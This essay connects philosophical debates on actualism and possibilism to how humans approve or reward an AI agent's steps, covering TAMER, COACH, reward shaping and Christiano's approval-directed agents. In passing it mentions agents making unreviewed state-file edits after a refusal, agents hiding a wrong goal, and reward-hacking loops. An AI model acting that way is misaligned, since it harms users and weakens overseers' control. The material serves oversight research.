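Goldman (1976) had defended actualism two years earlier in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, which describes a lecturer called Jones, who can go to the office or stay at home. The best thing she could do is go in, attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement that the college ought to have. But nobody has told her that the requirement is on the agenda, and if she went in, she would skip the meeting and talk to a student instead. She would wrongly suspect him of faking psychological problems to get out of her course and discourage him from seeking help, and he would later have a breakdown. If she stays at home, she will prepare her lectures, and the student will get help without her.

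Goldman concludes that Jones ought to stay at home. She sees little point in prescribing a step that makes a great result possible if the agent would follow it with something disastrous.

Goldman's main argument is that we already reason this way about other people. Someone who expects students to read confidential records doesn't leave the records lying around the office. Goldman asks why people should treat their own weaknesses differently. She can decide today not to read her own letters of recommendation tomorrow, but tomorrow she may change her mind, so in her view she has no more direct control over her later actions than over other people's. That claim about control is the most questionable part of the argument, because a decision made today often settles what a person does tomorrow.

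Some critics found it incoherent to treat a later act as inevitable when judging the first step but as a free choice when judging the later act itself. Goldman responds with an example of two drivers, Green and White, on a collision course. We take it as fixed that White will swerve to the right when we work out what Green ought to do, but we treat the swerve as one of several options when we work out what White ought to do. She thinks we can treat one person's earlier and later acts in the same way.

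What an agent ought to do can therefore change as events unfold. At first, Jones ought not to go to the meeting, because she would have to go to the office to get there. If she goes to the office anyway, she ought to attend the meeting, because attending would then lead to a better outcome than talking to the student.

### The charge that actualism excuses people

The usual objection to actualism is that it lets people escape a duty just because they wouldn't carry it out. In one of Goldman's examples, she has promised to return her students' papers on Wednesday. If she takes them home on Tuesday, she will get discouraged and watch television. If she takes some books home instead, she will do useful research. By her own principles she ought to take the books, so she apparently escapes the duty to grade because she is lazy.

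Goldman replies that her principles take a weakness as given only while the agent can't change it, and that they can require the agent to take steps to change it. She adds that doing everything one ought to do doesn't prove good character, because character also shows in what a person would have done in other circumstances. If the agent has simply decided not to grade the papers, the fault lies in that decision, and an extended version of Goldman's principles would apply to decisions as well as actions.

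These replies work better in cases about grading than in cases about worse acts. Goldman considers a robber who can murder a shopkeeper now or leave her alive to call for help. If she calls, a family of six will respond, and he will kill all of them. Goldman calls the case hard, but says that murdering the shopkeeper seems the best resolution. A possibilist would find this absurd, because the robber could refrain from killing anyone.

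Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism has a different difficulty. It implies that the professor ought to say no, because he wouldn't write if he said yes. It also implies that he ought to say yes and then write, because nothing else he can do is as good. He can't do both. Their answer, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought to do, because if he did say yes and write, the reason for saying no would disappear.

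In their view, the two verdicts are based on different comparisons, one between saying yes and saying no today, and the other among everything he could do over the coming weeks. This view commits them to denying what most people would take for granted, that if someone ought to say yes and write, then he ought to say yes.

### The charge that possibilism recommends disaster

According to possibilism, the professor should accept, even though accepting leads to the worst result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the student dies if the review isn't written. Possibilism still implies that the professor should accept, because he could write it.

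Possibilists reply that Professor Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional one to decline, given that he isn't going to write. The advice to decline is sensible, but it comes from the conditional obligation, which depends on the same prediction that actualists use.

Actualists also point to advice. A friend who knows the professor well would surely tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agreed that the friend should say this but denied that it would be true. On his account an adviser, like everyone else, ought to do the best they can, and sometimes that means giving false advice. He imagined a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to turn right.

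Possibilism can also be lenient. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, or spend tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity, and then give tomorrow. The two courses are equally good, but Andy will give only if he does the reading. Possibilism still permits the games because he could give after playing them. An approver who looked only at the best continuation would likewise ignore whether the agent will follow through. They would score deleting a build folder in one command and rebuilding it in another the same as chaining the two, since a perfect agent would finish either way.

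### Securitism and what the professor can settle today

Goldman revised her view in 1978 to give more weight to what an agent can decide now. Douglas Portmore developed this idea into *securitism* in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*. Roughly, on this view, a course of action counts as an option only if the agent can secure it now by forming the right intentions and holding attitudes that are themselves permissible.

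Under securitism, two professors who outwardly behave the same way can have different obligations. One would put the review off no matter how firmly he resolved today to write it. Accepting and writing it isn't an option for him now, so he ought to decline. The other intends to make a false promise, but he would write the review if he resolved to today, so he ought to accept and resolve to write it. This answers much of the complaint about excuses, because a bad intention doesn't release someone from a duty if they could drop that intention immediately.

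Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations* (2016), describe Gamer Gabi, who has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she can save three lives with it just by choosing to. But she knows that she would buy a games console instead, and nothing she resolves today will prevent that. So she buys the console today, to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. On a view with only a securitist kind of "ought", she has done nothing wrong. If waiting would also make the three deaths more painful, that view implies that she was obliged to buy the console today.

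Defenders of securitism can reply that she has to plan around a later choice she can't settle now, just as she would plan around somebody else's choice. They can add that she would still do wrong tomorrow if she kept the money and bought the console. This position is consistent, but it permits her to avoid tomorrow's wrong by making sure the three people die.

### Two kinds of "ought"

Timmerman and Cohen, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, propose *hybridism*, which uses both standards. The possibilist "ought" requires the best the agent could do, so Gabi ought to save the three lives and deserves criticism if she doesn't. The actualist "ought" guides action. It selects the best course the agent can bring about by forming intentions now, which minimizes wrongdoing given how the agent will behave later.

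Their first version did not limit this second "ought" to present intentions, and they found two faults in it. It could imply that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, as Jackson and Pargetter's view does, and its two obligations looked unrelated, as if combined to avoid counterexamples. The limit fixes the first fault. To address the second, they offer two refined versions. In one, both "oughts" are obligations, and in the other only one is.

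The table gives each view's verdict on the two professors.

| View | Would put it off whatever he resolves today | Would write it if he resolved to today |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism (Goldman's 1976 version) | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and write |
| Hybridism | Decline, but open to criticism for not accepting and writing | Accept and write |

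In practice, the professor should do much the same thing under hybridism as under securitism. Hybridism differs in what others can hold against him afterwards. The encyclopedia reported no consensus on which view is right.

### When somebody else has to say yes

These philosophers wrote about agents and their advisers. Applying their arguments to someone whose permission the agent needs goes beyond what they claimed, but much of the dispute is easier to settle in that case. Suppose the professor needs his department head's permission to do outside work, and she knows his record.

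To her, the professor's failure to write is another person's act, like White's swerve. She can allow or refuse the acceptance, but she can't write the review herself. An actualist would tell her to refuse because the professor won't write it. A possibilist would tell her to do the best *she* can, which is also to refuse. The two can still disagree about what the professor ought to do. Refusing also avoids the awkwardness of Feldman's false advice, because a refusal makes no claim about the professor's duty.

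In real life the head would have only a probability that the professor will write. Goldman assumed for simplicity that there is a fact about what the agent would do, and thought probabilistic versions of her principles would be fairly easy to construct. If the outcomes have the same values as in the build directory example, the threshold is again 60%, so the head should refuse if she thinks there is only a 30% chance that he will write.

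The complaint about excuses doesn't apply to her either. A professor who declines because he is lazy uses his own laziness to get out of work, but she is predicting someone else's. She would need an excuse if she said yes while expecting him to fail, and "he could have written it" would be a poor one, though it is a fair criticism of him.

Her position changes if she also makes later decisions. She can't make the professor write, any more than an approver can make an agent rebuild, but she can check after a month and, if he hasn't started, give the book to someone else. If a late review by someone else is worth 1, accepting is worth $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$, where $p$ is the chance that the professor writes the review. This is better than declining when $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%.

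But the lower threshold depends on her remembering to check. If she remembers only half the time, a failure by the professor is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 on average, and $p$ has to be above about 45%. So she has to predict her own behaviour as well as his. If she refuses because she expects to forget, she is using her own failing as an excuse, which is what critics of actualism object to.

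The securitist's question helps here because the professor may be able to settle the matter today. She could arrange with the editor now for the book to go to another reviewer automatically if her review hasn't arrived by a certain date. Similarly, someone approving a coding agent's commands can authorise the rebuild along with the deletion if they might be away from the screen when the agent asks to run the compiler.

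As in Jackson and Pargetter, approving both steps together is a different question from approving the first alone. A person can consistently refuse "delete the folder" but allow "delete the folder and rebuild it" as a single chained command, because the second request covers more of what happens next. The professor's department head could go further and ask him to write the review before he accepts, just as an agent can build the new folder before deleting the old one (build-then-swap).

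An approver who can only answer yes or no may have to approve an action even though the agent could do something better. The encyclopedia describes someone who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst, and who would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the only question is whether he should gamble, the answer is yes, even though going to work would be better. Likewise, if an approver refuses an agent's request, the agent may try something worse next, like the unreviewed edits to state files that Ji and colleagues recorded.

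An approver who can also talk to the agent can do better by telling it what it doesn't know. Jones made her mistake because she didn't know about the vote, and anyone who had seen the agenda could have sent her to the office and told her about it.

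## Human trainers who reward a robot's actions one at a time

The professor's department head can check on him, set a deadline or ask for the review in advance. Researchers usually gave the people training robots and game-playing programs far fewer options, often just two keys for marking what the learner had just done as good or bad. The researchers then had to decide how the learner should interpret a mark, in particular how much of the future it covered.

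A trainer who scores the deletion of the build directory could judge it on its own, together with the steps the agent is expected to take next, or together with the best steps it could take next. This choice matters more than it does for a single approval, because scores change the agent and so can change *p*, its chance of completing the rebuild.

### Marks that already include the future

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is an early and influential answer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive person considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the agent doesn't have to. The agent works like this:

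1. For each available action, it predicts the mark the trainer would give.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer gives a mark, it corrects its prediction to fit.
4. If the trainer presses nothing, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

The agent maximises only the next reward, so any foresight in its behaviour comes from the trainer.

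One of the two test tasks, Mountain Car, requires some foresight. A simulated car between two steep hills has to reach the top of one, but must first go back and forth to gain momentum. Driving away from the goal looks like a mistake unless the trainer thinks about the climb that follows. Nineteen people trained cars, and over twenty attempts their cars did better in total than cars trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though a version of the algorithm tuned for longer runs had caught up after about five attempts. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to mark single actions, so the program spread each mark over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

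Nine other people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, these agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while most of the methods Knox and Stone compared them with had learned almost nothing. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better, but one of the other methods reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on people's judgements, describes a trade-off in having an agent maximise only its present reward. The agent has no incentive to pursue long-term plans, which may prevent some kinds of misbehaviour, but the user has to work out which actions deserve credit and is responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

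### Marks that depend on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but didn't test it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every move, participants set a slider between −50, the harshest punishment, and 50, the highest praise.

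The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. The dog's behaviour on its first two walks depended on the participant's group. A "bad" dog went straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers had also shown everyone examples of the three kinds of behaviour and told them which kind of dog they had. On the third walk every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the marks for its first move.

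| Earlier behaviour | Mean mark | Median mark | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People praised the move when a bad dog made it and punished the same move when the other dogs made it. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a mark resembles the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. In the terms used for the build directory, this trainer is thinking of the expected continuation. They note that TAMER's marks, by contrast, can be read as values that assume the best possible play afterwards.

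The study is good evidence that marks depend on the learner's past, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage. The table's last column is calculated from the formula, and in the middle row it doesn't match the marks participants gave. Taking the detour has an advantage of zero for a dog that always takes it, but participants punished it. Perhaps they were comparing it with the shortest route they wanted the dog to take, or had lost patience. The "alright" and "good" groups also didn't differ significantly. Since participants marked the first move before they saw the rest of the walk, the study can't show whether they praised a bad dog because they expected it to go around the green squares or just because it had done something different.

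### Three ways of giving feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues identify three useful training strategies that the advantage captures. The build directory numbers can illustrate all of them.

With *differential feedback*, the trainer gives a bigger reward for a bigger improvement over the agent's current behavior. For example, an agent might always leave the folder alone, which is worth 2. Deleting it then has an advantage of 6 if the agent would rebuild successfully 90% of the time, but only 1 if it would succeed 65% of the time.

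With *diminishing returns*, praise fades as the agent adopts the behaviour. If the agent with a 90% success rate already deletes the folder with probability *q*, its average is 2 + 6*q* and the advantage of deleting is 6(1 − *q*), which is 6 at first, 3 when it deletes half the time, and 0 when it always does. The trainer can eventually stop giving marks without undoing what the agent has learned.

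With *policy shaping*, the trainer praises an imperfect action while it improves on the agent's usual behavior and punishes it once the agent usually does better. An agent that nearly always deletes the broken folder and never rebuilds it gets about +12 for leaving the folder alone. Once the agent learns to build the replacement first and swap it in, which is worth 9.2 with a 90% success rate, it gets about −7.2 for leaving the broken folder alone.

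Praise could also fade because trainers get bored. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) report that several TAMER studies found plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. They also describe an experiment in which the agent was designed to behave worse whenever feedback became less frequent. This drew more feedback but lowered the agent's performance, so at least some trainers whose feedback had dropped off were still watching.

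### The robot demonstration

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH, "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". A positive mark makes the agent more likely to repeat an action, and a negative mark makes it less likely to. The agent doesn't try to predict marks.

The experiment used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds based on a camera image. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give rewards of −1, +1 or +4. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. Examples include following the ball, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

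A robot trained with TAMER failed because it treated each reward as a complete judgment of its action. The trainer had taught it to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, and to drive forward when only a cylinder was present. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. Because one reward was less than the many it had received earlier, the robot lowered its estimate of the value of staying still until driving forward looked better. COACH strengthens an action after any positive reward, so a trainer can safely give less praise over time.

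The most elaborate behaviour depended on a reward that covered many actions. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4. An *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the agent's recent actions, spread that reward over the earlier steps. An action from one second earlier keeps about a fifth of its weight under the settings for +1, but an action from a minute earlier keeps about 83% under those for +4. The trainer could therefore wait until the robot arrived and reward the whole approach, much as a chess program counts the pieces only after the captures are over. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

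This was a demonstration by one trainer, who was also a co-author, and it doesn't show how well strangers would do.

### When advantage marks lead to good behaviour

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined whether one algorithm could learn from three kinds of trainer feedback: the immediate reward, whether the action was the one the trainer wanted, and the action's advantage. Their revised algorithm, E-COACH, converges under all three. The original COACH ignores the discount rate, so it can settle on a poor policy in tasks where later rewards should count for less.

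E-COACH adds up each action's mark and all the marks that follow. With immediate rewards, this gives the action's total value. Advantage marks already count the future, so adding later ones looks like double counting, but it isn't. Whatever situation the agent reaches next, its actions there are on average exactly as good as its own average, so the expected advantage of every later step is zero:

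$$\mathbb{E}[A(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t] = 0 \quad \text{for } k > 0$$

The later marks cancel out on average, leaving only the action's own advantage.

TAMER did badly with immediate rewards in a simulated 10-by-10 grid because it always takes the action with the best next mark, and those marks didn't account for later consequences. A trainer who marked a file deletion −10 because the files were gone would teach a TAMER agent never to delete anything. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically mark actions by their immediate results alone.

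The proof assumes that marks exactly equal the advantage, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that a trainer can only estimate the learner's policy by watching its behavior. Even with perfect marks, the learner is only guaranteed to converge to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, or to a saddle point, where progress can stall. A local optimum can be much worse than the best policy.

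### The practice trap

Suppose an agent would complete half its rebuilds, so *p* = 0.5. Deleting the folder is then worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth 2, so an approver who considers what the agent is likely to do next correctly refuses the deletion. But the agent then never gets to rebuild, so it never improves, and the approver correctly refuses again next time.

Training with advantage marks gets stuck in the same place. If the agent deletes with probability *q*, its average result is

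$$2(1-q) + q(20p - 10)$$

A small increase in *p* improves this by 20*q* per unit of *p*, which is zero if the agent never deletes. A small increase in *q* changes it by 20*p* − 12 per unit of *q*, which is −2 at *p* = 0.5. At that value of *p*, an agent that never deletes therefore gains nothing from a small increase in either, although reliably deleting and rebuilding would be worth much more.

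If the agent could practise in a copy of the project until *p* reached 0.9, deleting would be worth 8 and the same approver would allow it.

A trainer who marked the deletion by its best continuation would also get the agent out of the trap, since the mark would be 10 whatever *p* was. But the agent would be practising on a real folder. At *p* = 0.5, a deletion averages 2 less than leaving the folder alone, and at 0.9 it averages 6 more. Thirty practice deletions would lose at most 60 in total if *p* never fell below 0.5, and ten later deletions at 0.9 would make up for that. But if *p* never rose, the trainer would keep praising deletions that do worse on average than leaving the folder alone. Knox and Stone say that an agent also has to try actions its trainer hasn't endorsed if the trainer doesn't know their value.

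Practice in a copy avoids those losses if the copy is separate from the live files, unlike the mirror with 614 links to them. The copy also has to resemble the real project. If it contained a library that the real machine lacked, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time in practice might succeed only 55% of the time on the real machine, and deleting would be worth 1. Finally, most deployed language models don't learn from a task just by doing it. Somebody has to train the model on the results, or the agent has to save what it learned, for example as a working build script.

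Building the replacement in a new folder removes the trap, because the approver can allow it at any *p* above zero and the agent can practise on real work from the start.

### Per-step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Another way to get an agent past a step that looks bad is to add a bonus for taking it, but this can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for each move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, going forward and back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The bicycle can then do better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

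Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every situation a number, its *potential* Φ, and adds to each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount rate. Whatever Φ is, the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it. The bicycle now gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so circling earns nothing extra.

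Adding the bonus subtracts the same number, $\Phi(s)$, from the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in situation *s*, so the order of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the task can't rely on any other form of bonus.

For the build directory, suppose the designer ignores discounting and gives the emptied folder a potential of 15 and the other situations 0. The table compares this with a flat bonus of 15 for deleting.

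| What the agent does | No bonus | Potential of 15 | Flat bonus of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the folder alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deletes and rebuilds | −10 + 20 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Deletes and stops | −10 + 0 = −10 | 5 − 15 = −10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

With the potential, the deletion looks good immediately, and the agent loses the 15 later whether or not it rebuilds. Deleting and then stopping earns more reward than leaving the folder alone if the agent gets the flat bonus instead.

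The designer must still subtract the 15 when the agent stops, which is easy to forget. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks that end, every final situation must have a potential of zero. If the emptied folder still had a potential of 15 when the agent stopped, deleting and stopping would be worth 5, just as with the flat bonus.

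This also explains when an agent can choose correctly by maximising only the next mark. If Φ is the true value of each situation under the best policy, the best action in the build example always scores 0 and every worse one scores below 0. Deleting the folder gets −10 + 20 − 10 = 0, and leaving it alone gets 2 − 10 = −8. This works only because the designer already knew the best continuation from every situation.

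A rougher potential still affects how the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A potential of 15 therefore works like initial optimism about empty folders. It could get an agent out of the practice trap by making it try the deletion early. If the rebuilds kept failing, experience would correct the optimism, but the early failures would still destroy real folders unless the agent practised in a copy.

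Designers now have language models write the rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, use general reward functions that the theorem doesn't cover, so a bad output can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay finishing. An approver who gives a point for each sensible-looking command could create the same problem if training adds up the points, since an agent could earn more by issuing more commands. MONA also trains an agent on approval of each step, but it avoids this problem by not adding up the approvals.

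### How people judge the steps of language-model agents

The virtual dog had a simple task, and its trainers could see everything it did. People who label the steps of today's agents may have to read hundreds of commands or clicks, and recent studies have measured how well they agree with one another.

People agree fairly well on whether an action fits the task. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled each of 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer as aligned with the task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. Their agreement score was 0.84 (1 is perfect), after another person had removed uninformative steps such as waiting. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), pairs of experts gave the same label to steps by tool-using agents 89.1% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.767. Interactive tasks produced more ambiguity.

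Agreement is much lower when people have to say which step caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read the full history of long failed runs and picked the step at the root of each failure. Two students chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A long run offers many more options than a short list of labels, so 40% is far better than chance. But the students often disagreed even though they knew everything that happened afterwards, and an approver has to judge a step without that knowledge.

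*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports better agreement, with scores between 0.78 and 0.94, on similar questions about failed coding runs, such as where a chain of errors begins. But Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked them against the run. Some of their agreement could come from starting with the same draft.

The labels in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) come closest to specifying which continuation a judge should assume. For each step a computer-use agent takes, people identify the subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. Because feasibility depends on what the agent could still do rather than what it probably will do, a deletion meant to prepare for a clean build could get the same label whether the agent is about to run the compiler or about to stop.

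## Christiano's approval-directed agent and the unlabelled memory cell

TAMER takes whichever action it predicts its trainer would mark highest. In December 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar rule for much more capable agents. For each available action, his agent estimates how its overseer, whom he called Hugh, would rate that action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this *approval-directed* behaviour, in contrast with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent chooses whatever it expects to bring about some outcome.

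Hugh doesn't have to spend those hours on every action, because the agent works from a prediction of what he would conclude.

Christiano expected such agents to be about as useful as goal-directed ones in most situations, and to fail more gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent just does careless work. Christiano argued that somebody would soon notice, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed the mistake.

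### What the ratings have to include

Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so the ratings take later events into account. To rate the deletion of the build directory, Hugh has to predict whether a rebuild will follow. But the agent's next action will be whatever it thinks Hugh would rate highest at that point, so Hugh is partly predicting his own later opinions, as the professor's department head was.

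Christiano claimed that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly one by one add up to behaviour he would approve of as a whole, just as steps that each maximise some quantity together maximise it. Christiano was writing about the agent's internal decisions, such as which calculation to do next, but the claim applies equally well to commands.

To be "coherent", Hugh has to use a $V$ on Monday that matches the ratings he would give on Tuesday. Suppose he would rate the deletion highly on Monday because he expects a rebuild. On Tuesday he would notice that the rebuild ties up the machine for an hour, and he would rate some other task higher. Each rating is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the project at −10.

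Christiano also accepted that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever is weaker, the agent or its overseer, Hugh, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh isn't always right. Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving them together.

How Hugh uses the scale also matters. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses. If Hugh would instead give 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for the detour, the agent takes the detour.

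Picking only a winner would distort the build directory decision in the same way. With a 55% chance of a successful rebuild, deleting turns out best 55% of the time, so the agent deletes. But deleting has an expected value of 20 × 0.55 − 10 = 1, less than the 2 for leaving the folder alone.

*Abstract approval-direction*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI, says that an overseer needs to know everything an AI system knows "and nothing more" to judge its action well enough to guide it. If the system is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and it can't know which, the overseer doesn't need to know either.

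"Everything the system knows" still covers a lot, including whether the agent making the deletion means to rebuild and, for an agent with a memory, what the contents of that memory stand for.

### Location 1724

In 2014 Christiano thought that an agent's internal decisions could be approval-directed too, but only down to a point. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. If it had to consult Hugh's opinion first, the consultation would itself involve moving data. Christiano also doubted that training an agent as a black box could make it approval-directed. He later changed his mind about this, and in 2016 he described a problem with how a trained agent would use its memory.

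Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to approve the step "write the current input to memory location 1724". The previous inputs were 5 and 8, and the current one is 3.

| How the agent will later read location 1724 | Is it right to write 3 there? |
|---|---|
| As the most recent input | Yes |
| As the largest input so far | No, it should still hold 8 |
| Never | It makes no difference |

Writing to a memory cell has no effect except through the agent's later behaviour, so a reviewer could know everything about the machine's present state and still not know whether to approve the write. When an agent deletes a folder, anyone can at least see that the folder is gone.

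None of the three questions about the deletion helps much here. If nothing follows the write, it is worth zero. If the agent does the best it can afterwards, nearly any write is fine unless it erases something the agent can't recover, because some way of reading the cell would make it useful. If the agent continues as expected, the write has a definite value, but finding it requires knowing how the agent's policy reads the cell, and that policy keeps changing during training.

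Suppose the agent reads the cell as the most recent input with probability $r$ and as the largest so far with probability $1-r$. Either convention would work. Writing the 3 is then right with probability $r$, and keeping the 8 is right with probability $1-r$. Early in training, when $r$ is about a half, the reviewer has no reason to prefer either. An agent trained on final results could settle on a convention by trial and error, but a reviewer who scores single steps can't, because, as Christiano concluded, there is no step-by-step notion of correctness.

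In the DataTalks.Club cleanup, Terraform's state file was a memory cell of this kind. Overwriting it harmed nothing until `terraform destroy` used it as a list of things to delete.

### Memory that a person can read

Christiano's remedy is to have the agent write its memory as questions and answers in ordinary language, so that a person can read it. The meaning of each entry then doesn't depend on what the agent does with it later.

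He illustrated this by finding the length of a list. Here is a version with the list 7, 4, 9 and three registers, which are just named places to store something:

| | Register A | Register B | Register C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | How long is the list 7, 4, 9? | The answer to A is 0 plus the length of 7, 4, 9. | (empty) |
| Step 1 | (same) | The answer to A is 1 plus the length of 4, 9. | (empty) |
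| Step 2 | (same) | The answer to A is 2 plus the length of 9. | (empty) |
| Step 3 | (same) | The answer to A is 3 plus the length of an empty list. | (empty) |
| Step 4 | (same) | (same) | The answer to A is 3. |

Register A holds the question and never changes, so the other two can refer to it. Register B holds the progress so far. To check step 2, a reviewer compares the old sentence in B with the new one. Removing the 4 shortens the list by one, so the count has to go up by one, and it does. If the agent had removed the 4 and left the count at 1, the reviewer would catch the error without knowing how long the full list is or what the agent plans to do next. Register C gets its value only when B refers to an empty list, and the reviewer can check that from B alone.

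The sentence in B is true at the start, and no approved step makes it false, so the answer in C is right. Programmers use the same reasoning to prove that loops work, and they call such a sentence an *invariant*. The reviewer checks that what the agent writes is true and, at a later step, that the agent has drawn the right conclusion from what it reads, and neither check requires a forecast.

Without the words, the difficulty comes back. Suppose location 1724 holds the count and location 1725 holds the rest of the list, and after step 1 they contain 1 and "4, 9". To take step 2, the agent first writes 2 into location 1724. The count plus the number of items left is now 4 instead of 3, until the agent also shortens the list. The first write looks like a mistake and makes sense only because of the second, like a deletion before a rebuild. The sentence in B avoids this by changing the count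 and the list together, much as a database transaction hides the state between its `BEGIN` and its `COMMIT`.

Even with labels, the reviewer has to make some judgements about the future. An agent could copy the same true sentence into B forever, and every step would be correct, so the reviewer also has to decide whether a step helps. This is easy when each step shortens a list and much harder when the agent is choosing which lemma to try next.

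### Overwriting and long lists

Ought, a non-profit research organisation with Christiano on its board, developed these ideas further. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes ways to split a task among many people who each have 15 minutes. For example, a worker multiplying 351 by 5019 asks others for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, then adds up the parts. The reply 1,505,700 correctly answers "What is 300 × 5019?" no matter who uses it or why.

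A list with a million items is too long to put in a register, so the register can hold a *pointer* to the list instead. For example, register B could hold "2 plus the length of #5", where #5 is a pointer to a list that the worker can open. Opening it shows one item and another pointer to the rest, which is all a reviewer needs to check one step.

Overwriting is harder to judge. In another of Ought's examples, the task is to find how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. Register A holds the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and register B holds a list of possible approaches. The next step applies each approach and stores the results in register A, which erases the volume. With clear labels, the reviewer can see exactly what will be erased, but whether anyone will need it again depends on the later steps. Here the loss is small, because a worker can ask for the volume again.

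Christiano's later design avoids the question by letting workers only create new messages that refer to old ones, never change anything. He explained that it is completely unclear when an agent "should" change part of its memory, because every program that does so relies on its own assumptions about how the rest of the program uses that memory. If nothing gets overwritten, a worker only has to consider which reply would be accurate and helpful. This uses more storage, but storing text is cheap.

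### What has to fit into words

The drawback of this remedy is that the agent must be able to express every step as a readable statement or question whose meaning is already fixed. A chess player's feeling that a bishop is badly placed, for example, is hard to express this way.

In a talk, Ought (2018) stressed that the restriction doesn't rule out any algorithm, because workers who pass each other labelled messages can in principle carry out any computation. The difficulty is coming up with the right program through short, separate pieces of work. The talk's hardest example is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts and hunches. People who each get 15 minutes would have to replace all of that with something written down, and the speaker admitted it wasn't entirely clear how.

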